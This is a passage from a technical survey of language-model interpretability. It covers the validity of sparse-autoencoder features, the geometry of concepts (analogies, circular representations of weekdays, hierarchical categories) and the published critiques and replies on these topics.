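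They trained TopK dictionaries, each with 64 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the learned E and U left in place
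- the trained model with a new random input vector every time a token occurs, so that even the same word never looks the same twice

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then described 100 features from each dictionary. To score each description, the model used it alone to predict whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature.

In many settings, dictionaries from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained model. Only the version with inconsistent input vectors scored near chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. The gap shrank as the models grew.

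In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature responds to "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a randomized version of the model, another feature responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A random network receives the same vector every time a token occurs, and its layers apparently leave enough of that vector intact for an SAE to find. Such a feature gets a high score because it is easy to describe, but it only indicates which token is present.

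Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, and this did separate the networks. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Such features, which would include the hazard feature, are better evidence of a learned concept than a high average score. Heap and colleagues claim only that these averages don't show what training has added, not that SAEs fail to find it.

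### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and making part of the SAE random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, and training changed only its thresholds and the decoder.

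They tested the dictionaries partly by editing facts. To move Paris to Japan, for example, they replaced some of the feature strengths at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country but leaves other facts alone, such as the language that people speak in Paris. In Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features, the scores were:

| Dictionary | Share of variance rebuilt (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
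| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The second row, which looks like the most damaging result for SAEs, is less damaging than it seems because training can still give these features a great deal of learned content. A direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

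Fixed random directions are a cleaner control, though still not fully random, because the encoder could learn when each feature should be active. They do clearly worse than the trained dictionary on both measures, but they matched it on another test. When texts were classified by topic, sentiment or language using the single best feature, both dictionaries were right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match a topic by chance.

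Artificial data allow a more direct test because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE one feature per direction. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK reconstructed about two thirds of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7–9%. Nearly all the directions found were among the most common.

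Real hidden states may be easier to decompose because 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions are far less crowded than 20 in 100. But they may also be harder, because real concepts often occur together, while the artificial ones were independent. Either way, a dictionary can rebuild most of a vector from the wrong parts. These methods are most likely to miss the rare concepts for which a larger dictionary would be most useful.

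### Do different dictionaries agree?

Arora and colleagues chose 2,000 atoms partly because repeated runs then gave similar results. A large share of the atoms from one random start closely matched atoms from another, and merging the two sets without duplicates gave a set of about the same size. We would expect this if the atoms reflected structure in the word vectors rather than effects of the method.

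SAEs seem to be less stable. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. In the same year, Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find canonical units of analysis, meaning one basic set of features that any good dictionary should contain. Dooms and Wilhelm's results also show that the entries change with dictionary size. A small dictionary has no room for individual tokens, features in a medium-sized one often cover several tokens, and features in a large one tend to respond to specific tokens. If the model had a fixed list of concepts, a larger dictionary should add the missing ones and leave the rest unchanged.

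Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues point out that some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on a curve, and that different sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well. For a circle in a plane, one dictionary might have four features that point up, down, left and right, and another might have the same four turned by 45 degrees. Both rebuild every point on the circle perfectly from at most two features. Yet no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, so a search for close matches would find none.

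This could explain some of the disagreement, but it isn't clear how much. It also means that a dictionary's features are evidence about its training run as well as the model. In the example, the circle is in the model, but the choice of four directions came from the training run. For the hazard feature, it would be useful to check whether dictionaries from other runs contain something similar, either as one feature or as a small group.

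### Does the model use the features?

The usual test is to strengthen a feature and see what the model writes, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Their result shows that the feature affects the output, but strengthening any direction that makes the word "bridge" more likely could have a similar effect.

Editing facts is more demanding because the edit must leave the model's other information about Paris intact. A successful edit shows that the chosen features together carry the information about the country in a form the model uses. It doesn't show that the model uses each feature as a separate unit, since dictionaries with random directions also had some success. The researchers train a separate selection of features for these edits, and a large dictionary contains many combinations that could work.

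A failed intervention is just as hard to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if a concept lies on a curve, strengthening one feature can push the hidden state off the curve to a place the model never normally uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, they instead moved hidden states gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way. This result shows that the model uses the position on the curve, but it provides little evidence about any single SAE feature because they calculated the averages from labelled examples.

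The most convincing test for a concept without a token would be to remove its feature in texts that share no vocabulary. Suppose that removing the hazard feature made GPT-2 worse at continuing sentences about both rust and foreclosure, but not at continuing other sentences with the same words. Removing random features of equal strength should have less effect. These results would be hard to explain by the current token, and they would show that the model uses one representation for both kinds of harm.

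## How are latent concepts arranged in space?

The features in a dictionary are directions, so they have positions relative to one another. If a model only had to pack in as many features as possible, we would expect it to spread their directions out evenly, and the angle between two features would carry no information about their meaning. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Yuxiao Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for additional structure in Gemma-2-2b at three scales: relations between a few concepts, groups of features, and the shape of the whole cloud of features.

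### Parallelograms

In word2vec, the vectors for man, woman, king and queen lie roughly at the corners of a parallelogram. Li and colleagues looked for this shape among SAE features. They subtracted feature directions in pairs and clustered the differences. If one cluster contained the differences between many countries and their capitals, the dictionary would have a consistent direction for that relation.

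This search "found mostly noise". The researchers then examined the model's hidden states in layer 0, using word pairs with a known relation, such as Austria and Vienna. These pairs were also far from forming parallelograms. The differences between the paired words' hidden states varied most along a direction that mainly reflected the difference in length between the two words' last tokens.

An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a hidden state has only three entries:

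| Word | Which country | Capital city | Number of letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuba | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Havana | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Bern | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Havana − Cuba is (0, 1, 2) and Bern − Switzerland is (0, 1, −7). Their cosine similarity is −0.82, so they point in nearly opposite directions, although both lead from a country to its capital. Without the last column, both differences are (0, 1) and the parallelogram is perfect.

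Real hidden states have no labelled entry for length. Li and colleagues therefore used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions w that make this ratio large:

(variation between relations along w) / (variation within each relation along w)

Length varies a lot among country–capital pairs, so a direction for length scores badly and is removed. After this step, the differences formed much tighter groups and the parallelograms appeared.

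Part of this improvement comes from the method itself, however, because it uses each pair's relation label to choose directions in which the groups look tight. With fewer pairs than dimensions, it could find such directions even if the labels were random. A fair test would use word pairs that weren't used to choose the directions, but Li and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report a better result for the SAE features, so their parallelograms are evidence about hidden states and not about the dictionary.

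### Meaning and spelling in one vector

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) provides better evidence from Llama-2-7b. To remove irrelevant information, it uses the weights of attention heads that copy earlier text rather than the word pairs.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy text using two kinds of heads. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, and models need them to repeat nonsense. Concept induction heads copy whole words by meaning, and models rely on them to translate single words. With the token induction heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

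Each head has a matrix V that extracts information from a hidden state x and a matrix O that writes it to another position. The product OV therefore determines what the head can pass on from x. To build the concept lens, Feucht, Wallace and Bau added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads:

L = Σ O_h V_h

The token lens is the same sum for the 80 strongest token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by one of these lenses emphasises the information that its heads copy.

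To test analogies, Feucht and colleagues ran phrases such as "She travelled to Athens" through the model and took the hidden state at the last token. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in that set of analogies. Accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% through the concept lens, which is about as accurate as the model's own answers when given five examples in the prompt. They report on the paper's project page that the token lens raised accuracy on word-form analogies, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, from about 30% to about 80%.

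Adding up the products for all the model's heads worked less well on most sets of analogies, so the choice of heads matters. Results also depended on the type of analogy. Noun plurals worked through both lenses, as you might expect, since "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Verb forms such as "search" and "searches" worked only through the token lens. Opposites can't form parallelograms, because if adding a vector v turns "possible" into "impossible", adding it again would have to turn "impossible" back into "possible", which requires v to be zero.

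A hidden state contains both the meaning and the written form of a word, in at least partly different directions. Cosine similarity between raw hidden states reflects both, so two words with similar meanings can look far apart because they are written differently. To compare meanings alone, a researcher first has to remove the information about written form.

The two lenses don't split the space into separate parts. A single head can pass on at most 128 dimensions, but 80 heads together can cover all 4,096. Keeping only the 256 strongest dimensions of each lens didn't reduce accuracy, though, so the information needed for these analogies takes up a small part of the space.

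Since the heads were not fitted to the analogies, this result is less circular than the one from discriminant analysis. The test is easier than it may sound, though, because Beijing is compared only with the other countries and capitals in the set. The result also doesn't show that the model finds capitals by adding and subtracting vectors. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later feed-forward layers do something similar, because Merullo and colleagues found layers in GPT-2 medium that output a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Nobody has yet shown that these layers use the information that the concept heads copy.

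### Features that occur together

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues asked whether features that tend to be active in the same texts have similar directions. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, since neurons with similar functions are often close together in the brain.

They used a dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with about 16,000 features, of which about 41 are active at a typical token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they then computed the phi coefficient:

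φ = (both × neither − only A × only B) / √(A × not A × B × not B)

Each term is a number of blocks. Suppose features A and B are each active in 20 of 100 blocks. If they were unrelated, they would be active together in about 4 blocks, and φ would be about 0. If they are active together in 10, φ is (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / 1,600, or 0.375.

An algorithm divided the features into groups, called lobes, using only these values and not the features' directions. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

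To test whether the lobes also occupy separate regions of space, the researchers regrouped the features by cosine similarity alone and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. As controls, they shuffled the group labels and replaced the features with random directions. The agreement between groupings was 954 standard deviations above its control, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 above its own.

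These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the link is, because with 16,000 features even a slight tendency can be many standard deviations above chance. They also don't explain the link. A code lobe might reflect shared tokens rather than shared meaning, since code contains brackets and operators that are rare in prose. Heap and colleagues found features for single tokens in networks with random weights, so it would be useful to know whether dictionaries from such networks also have a code lobe.

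There is some evidence against this explanation. Features with similar directions occurred together in both layer 0 and layer 12, but the link was weaker in layer 0. If tokens were the whole cause, the link should be at least as strong there, where the network has done the least processing.

### The shape of the whole cloud

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues asked whether feature directions are spread evenly. They found the cloud's principal axes, which are the directions in which it is widest, and the variance along each one (its eigenvalue). In an evenly spread cloud, the variances would be nearly equal. In Gemma-2-2b they fall off roughly as a power law, meaning that the variance along the k-th axis is proportional to k raised to some negative power:

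| Layer | Power | Variance along the 100th axis, compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.24 | 33% |
| 12 | −0.47 | 11% |
| 24 | −0.25 | 32% |

The cloud is most elongated in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers compress information into fewer directions, perhaps to represent abstract concepts more efficiently, but they haven't tested this. The slope may also depend on the SAE. If training assigns many features to one subject, the cloud becomes wider in that subject's directions, even if the model's hidden states are the same. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer would show how much the SAE affects the slope.

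The paper also concludes that features cluster most strongly in the middle layers, but this conflicts with its definition of clustering entropy. It defines clustering entropy as the entropy of a structureless (Gaussian) cloud minus the entropy of the actual cloud, so stronger clustering should give a higher value. Yet it reports lower values in the middle layers and interprets them as stronger clustering.

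### Do the directions match human associations?

The elongated shape would make sense if many concepts are related. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline found that the scales on which people rate words, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, overlap in embedding tables much as they do in human ratings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the study in the middle layers with the same survey, where they could include all 360 of its words, not just those that are single tokens.

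The study used layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It averaged each word's hidden states over four prompts, such as "Tell me about army", and built a direction for each of 32 scales from ten pairs of antonyms. Words' positions along a direction correlated with their human ratings at between about 0.3 and just over 0.8, depending on the scale. Scales whose ratings correlated in the survey also tended to have similar directions in the model.

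If the 32 directions were at right angles, any three principal components would account for about 9% of their variation. The first three accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. The first component matched the good–bad dimension in the survey. The second and third didn't individually match their survey counterparts well, but all three together covered a similar space to the survey's three. The matching method rotates both sets of components to make them agree as closely as possible, so some of that agreement is automatic.

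The researchers also tested whether the overlap affects the model's answers. They moved the hidden states for a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" by a third of their length, then asked whether the model associated the word more with "soft" or "hard". The closer the two scales were in direction, the more the answer shifted. In the large model, this shift was much smaller, but so was the shift on the scale they meant to change. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

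As in the embedding-table experiment, part of the effect may come from the model repeating an antonym it can detect in the altered state. But changing one concept can clearly change the model's answers about another, and the angle between the two concepts helps predict how much.

### Concepts that form a circle

A scale from soft to hard needs only one direction, but some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a line. Sunday comes just before Monday, but a line running from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. On a circle, every day is next to both of its neighbours.

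A concept can need two numbers without being two-dimensional. A model could store latitude and longitude, for example, as separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a feature irreducible only if no choice of axes divides it into parts that are independent of each other or that are never active together. A circle meets this condition. Its points have the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), whose squares add up to 1, so knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. For most points, both coordinates are also active.

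Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE features with similar directions, rebuilding the hidden states from one group at a time, and looking at the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Seven days divide a circle into steps of about 51 degrees, so Wednesday is about 103 degrees further around than Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the hidden state around the circle changed the answers as this predicts. For these questions, there is evidence that the circle exists, has a meaning, and affects what the model does.

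### What distance along a curve means

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) offer a general theory of such shapes. They define a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them. For example, the values could be the dates of the year, with distance measured in days. They assume that each value has its own direction in the model and that a small change in the value changes the direction only a little. The directions must then form a shape of the same basic type as the set of values, so the dates of the year form a loop, though it may be bent or stretched.

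They also assume that for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them, and falls as d grows. For small distances, it is then approximately 1 − cd² for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos, so

‖u − v‖² ≈ 2cd²

Each small step along the curve is therefore √(2c) times as long as the corresponding step between values, so distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. Straight-line distance between distant points need not be proportional, because the line can cut across a bend.

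Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, but they weren't evenly spaced. A logarithmic scale of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 take up more than four times as much of the curve as those from 1900 to 1910. The researchers chose this scale after even spacing had failed to fit, so it needs testing on another model. Dates of the year also fitted the theory well, with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted it weakly, but both results came from an OpenAI model that embeds whole texts.

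The days and months in Mistral 7B appear as circles when plotted in two dimensions, but the curves also bend through a third. This bend may help the model pick out values in the middle of a range. Suppose a hidden state records a temperature z between 0 (freezing) and 1 (very hot). A weighted sum of its entries can rise or fall with z, but it can't pick out comfortable temperatures in the middle. If the state also records z², which bends the line into a curve, the weighted sum z − z² is highest at ½.

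### Is there anything between Wednesday and Thursday?

A smooth curve drawn through the points for the seven days of the week also passes through the gaps between them, and those gaps may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Mentioning an early time of day shifted a day's hidden state towards the previous day, and a late time shifted it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later tested the gaps more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

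They moved the hidden state for a day around the circle in equal steps. In layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. In layer 28, the change was smoother. This may explain why Bhalla and colleagues saw answers change smoothly when they moved hidden states from Wednesday to Thursday in layer 19. Late in the network, a state is closer to a prediction, so a mixture of two states may produce a mixture of two answers.

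Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation due to the time was outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, times shifted the state as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". A move of the same size along a separate late–early direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

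The gaps between days also stay mostly empty when the day is uncertain. When a sentence didn't specify whether a flight was on Monday or Tuesday, the state mostly moved along the line from the centre of the circle to one of the days, rather than along the line between the two days. In nearly 50,000 web page excerpts that each ended in the name of a day, the states formed seven clusters with few in between.

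For days of the week, the evidence now favours seven separate states in a circular order. This doesn't contradict the main result of Engels and colleagues, since seven points on a circle still need two dimensions and a model can still step from one to the next. The web excerpts are a harsh test, though, because the researchers took the hidden state at the day's own token, and much of that vector comes from the token itself. Temperature or age may behave differently, because people talk about values in between.

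### One curve, many features

An SAE could represent a circle with a few features that together span its plane, but several of them would have to be active at most points, which training penalises. Engels and colleagues point out that the penalty is lower if the SAE learns many features, each covering a small part of the circle. With one feature per day of the week, the SAE can reconstruct each day's state from a single active feature.

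For days, that may be a reasonable description, if there really are only seven states. It becomes more awkward for concepts with many values. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

| Pattern | Features that represent the curve |
| --- | --- |
| Capture | The same small group is active at every point |
| Shattering | Different features cover different stretches, with little overlap |
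| Dilution | Many overlapping features, several of them active at each point |

To see which one occurs in practice, they trained dictionaries of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The usual result was dilution, because rebuilding the curves took many more features than the curves have dimensions, and the features overlapped. For calendar years, most dictionaries had features for the decade and features for the last digit, which became active once every ten years. None of these features represents the whole timeline, which appears only when they are combined.

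Modell and colleagues suspect that curves also explain much of feature splitting, in which a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The larger dictionary may only divide the same curve into shorter pieces, without adding any new concepts.

The separate directions for the weekdays are hard to group because some point in nearly opposite ways. In the plane of the weekday circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday have one of −0.90. Engels and colleagues could find the circle because their method links neighbours, which can join all seven days in a chain. A method that requires every pair in a group to be similar will miss the circle.

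Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity in a small test, using only three features each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between the features' directions didn't separate the three concepts. Measures based on which features are active together did better. One of these estimates the direct link between two features after allowing for how common each is and for their links to other features. It can also detect features that tend not to be active on the same token, as might be true of those for Monday and Thursday. When the researchers applied it to a whole dictionary, they also found a group of features that seems to represent the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

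A different remedy is to train dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested this on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces. The learned groups recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for single features from a standard SAE. The data matched the method's assumptions, so a good result was likely. In vision models, the concepts the method found typically had two to four dimensions.

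On a map of feature space with one dot per feature, such as the one Li and colleagues drew, a concept that forms a curve can appear as dozens of dots, and those dots can be far apart. The number of dots in a region therefore reflects how finely the SAE divided its concepts as well as how many the model has. This splitting affects the lobe for code and mathematics less, because Li and colleagues grouped features by whether they occur in the same 256 tokens, and features split from one concept, such as those for different days, can easily do so. It affects the slope of the eigenvalues more, because cutting one curve into more pieces adds dots in the same few dimensions.

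## Do broader and narrower concepts stand in a fixed geometric relation?

Every dog is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that such broader and narrower concepts stand in a fixed geometric relation. To get from a broad concept to a narrower one, a model should add a vector at right angles to the broad concept's vector.

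### Which angles count

Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how we measure angles, and a model's predictions don't determine which measure to use. If we double one entry of every token vector in U and halve the same entry of every final hidden state, all the scores h · u_y stay the same, but the angles between token vectors change.

Park and colleagues choose the measure using concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors that puts the directions for any two such concepts at right angles. To estimate it, they whiten U:

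g_y = C^(−1/2) (u_y − ū)

Here ū is the average token vector, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the token vectors vary. The whitened vectors vary equally in all directions, and their ordinary dot products serve as the causal inner product.

A concept in this theory is a set of tokens. "Mammal" is the set that contains "dog", "cats", "Tiger" and so on, and one concept is narrower than another if its set lies inside the other's. Adding the vector for "animal" to the hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. That works only if all animal words have the same dot product with the vector, so "cat" must be exactly as much an animal as "dog". Words outside the concept must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then give the vector ℓ_w for concept w the length that makes

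ℓ_w · g_y = |ℓ_w|² for every word y in w, and 0 for every other word

Directions alone have no length, so this step is what allows us to subtract one concept from another. If z is a narrower concept inside w, the main theorem is

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

Otherwise, adding "animal" would also change the odds of a mammal against other animals.

### Animal, mammal and dog

These invented vectors meet all the conditions: animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0) and dog = (1, 1, 1).

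| Word | Word's vector | Dot product with animal | With mammal | With dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| terrier | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | (1, 1, −2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sparrow | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared lengths of the three concept vectors are 1, 2 and 3, and each word's score on a concept is either that concept's squared length or zero. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. The step from mammal to dog is (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to both the animal and mammal vectors. The concept vectors themselves are not at right angles to each other. Animal and mammal, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.71, because the mammal vector is the animal vector plus the step between them.

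The members of a category, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Two members form a line segment, and three usually form a triangle and four a tetrahedron. In the example, bird would be (1, −1, 0), and the edge from mammal to bird, (0, −2, 0), is at right angles to the vector for animal. The theory predicts the same for larger categories, so the whole triangle for mammal, bird and fish should be at right angles to that vector.

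### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. Park and colleagues took from it 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector with a version of linear discriminant analysis that looks for a direction along which the category's words have a high average and vary little. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

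When the vectors were estimated from 70% of each category's words, the held-out 30% scored close to the predicted value and random words scored close to zero. When the token vectors were shuffled among the words first, the held-out words also scored close to zero. The words in a WordNet category therefore share something in U that an arbitrary set of words does not.

The researchers also added the difference between two concepts to the hidden state. Adding "animal minus plant" raised the log odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average, multiplying the odds by about 170. The log odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so for a typical pair of words the odds rose or fell by a factor of about three. These results are weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than they seem, because each change equals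 the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, whatever the text, and can be calculated from U without running the model.

All these results are about the unembedding matrix U. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output, so its results also describe its input embeddings, but LLaMA-3-8B has a separate input matrix E that the researchers did not test. The results also don't extend to the middle layers, because whitening U makes sense only where the softmax connects hidden states to token vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method needs single-token words, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", and proposes a different method for such names that examines the middle layers.

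### Toasters, penguins and jelly

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that shouldn't have this geometry. One set was emotions, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. Another was nonsense categories, including one that began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". They also replaced U with an untrained random matrix. The plots looked much the same in every case, with apparent right angles and categories at the corners of polytopes.

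They blame whitening and high dimension. Whitening spreads the token vectors out, and if there were at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could put them all at right angles to one another. Suppose it gives "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). We declare that all three are "blorps" and that toasters and penguins are a special kind of blorp. Averaging the words gives each concept a vector of the required length:

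| Concept | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Blorp | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Special blorp | (½, ½, 0) |
| Step from one to the other | (⅙, ⅙, −⅓) |

The dot product of the first and last rows is 1/18 + 1/18 − 1/9 = 0, exactly as the theorem requires, and the same happens for any subset of any set. (Golechha and colleagues' own example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, which breaks this particular relation, but their argument holds with averages.)

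Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so the made-up hierarchy would still nearly fit the predicted geometry.

The polytopes are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and three random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. A commenter on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, repeated the plot with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets also formed corners, but closer to the centre than the corners for animal categories. We would expect this if words in a real category share a component that averaging preserves, while the vectors of unrelated words mostly cancel.

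### The revised test

Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the critics' plot couldn't show the angle between joy and sadness because they had never computed a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found a cosine similarity of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the typical chance value. The similarity between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, whereas a right angle would give 0. The vectors for joy and sadness are therefore mildly similar, like those of antonyms in embedding tables, rather than perpendicular or opposite.

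Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the revised version adds several. One of them replaces the broader concept with a random one, which moves the cosine similarity far from zero. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that everything is perpendicular to everything else, but any unrelated vectors would also give a value far from zero. If two concepts have perpendicular vectors of equal length, subtracting one from the other gives a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.71 to the one subtracted.

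The shuffled vectors are a better control. They also give right angles when all words are included, and an appendix to the revised paper explains this with much the same argument as the one about blorps. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the narrower category's sample no longer lay inside the broader one's. The table gives the cosine similarity between ℓ_w and ℓ_z − ℓ_w. The last row gives the values we calculated for averages of random vectors when the narrower category contains a quarter to a half of the broader one's words.

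| Vectors | All words | Separate 70% samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma's U | about 0 | about 0 |
| U with its vectors shuffled | about 0 | about −0.2 |
| Random vectors, calculated | 0 | −0.16 to −0.24 |

The real and shuffled vectors now differ, so set membership alone can't explain the result for U. But the calculation also shows that the −0.2 arises because an average of unrelated vectors depends heavily on which words are sampled, so two separate samples no longer fit together. Averages of related words vary much less between samples because the words share a component. The revised test therefore mostly confirms what the held-out words had already shown, that the words in a WordNet category have something in common.

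The right angle does show that mammals are, on average, neither more nor less "animal" than other animals, which was not guaranteed. However, animals whose names start with A to M would probably pass the same test, and they count as a narrower concept under the paper's definition. Neither side reports testing arbitrary subsets of real categories.

Sibling categories are better evidence that U reflects the taxonomy. Mammal and bird have hardly any words in common, but their vectors are similar in the real U and nearly perpendicular after shuffling. Across the noun hierarchy, categories that are close together in WordNet tend to have similar vectors. This similarity supports the theory's prediction that mammal and bird share a component for "animal", but it doesn't require an exact right angle between the animal vector and the vector from animal to mammal.

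### A taxonomy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026) offer a simpler explanation for this layout in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". Nava and Wyart assume that, after adjusting for word frequency, this tendency depends only on the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy and weakens with every step.

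Take four words, flower, tree, bird and fish. Suppose that each scores 1 with itself, 0.4 with its sibling and 0.1 with the other two. We can break this table of scores into patterns, as with the kings and queens earlier:

| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 1.6 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 1.2 |
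| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.6 |

The broad division is stronger than the fine ones. Nava and Wyart prove that, under their assumptions, the leading splits of any regular binary tree appear in order from broadest to finest. They confirmed this pattern in word2vec vectors for many 15-word pieces of WordNet and also found it in Gemma 2B's output vectors.

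Word2vec has no mechanism for handling hierarchies, so if its vectors have the same layout as Gemma's, that layout is not evidence that a language model has one. Nava and Wyart suggest that these word statistics also produce the near-right angles, without any exactly perpendicular concept directions.

Whitening evens out the strengths of the patterns across the whole table, so it tends to hide the order from broad to fine. But Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappear when they centre U without whitening it.

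### Concepts as objects and attributes

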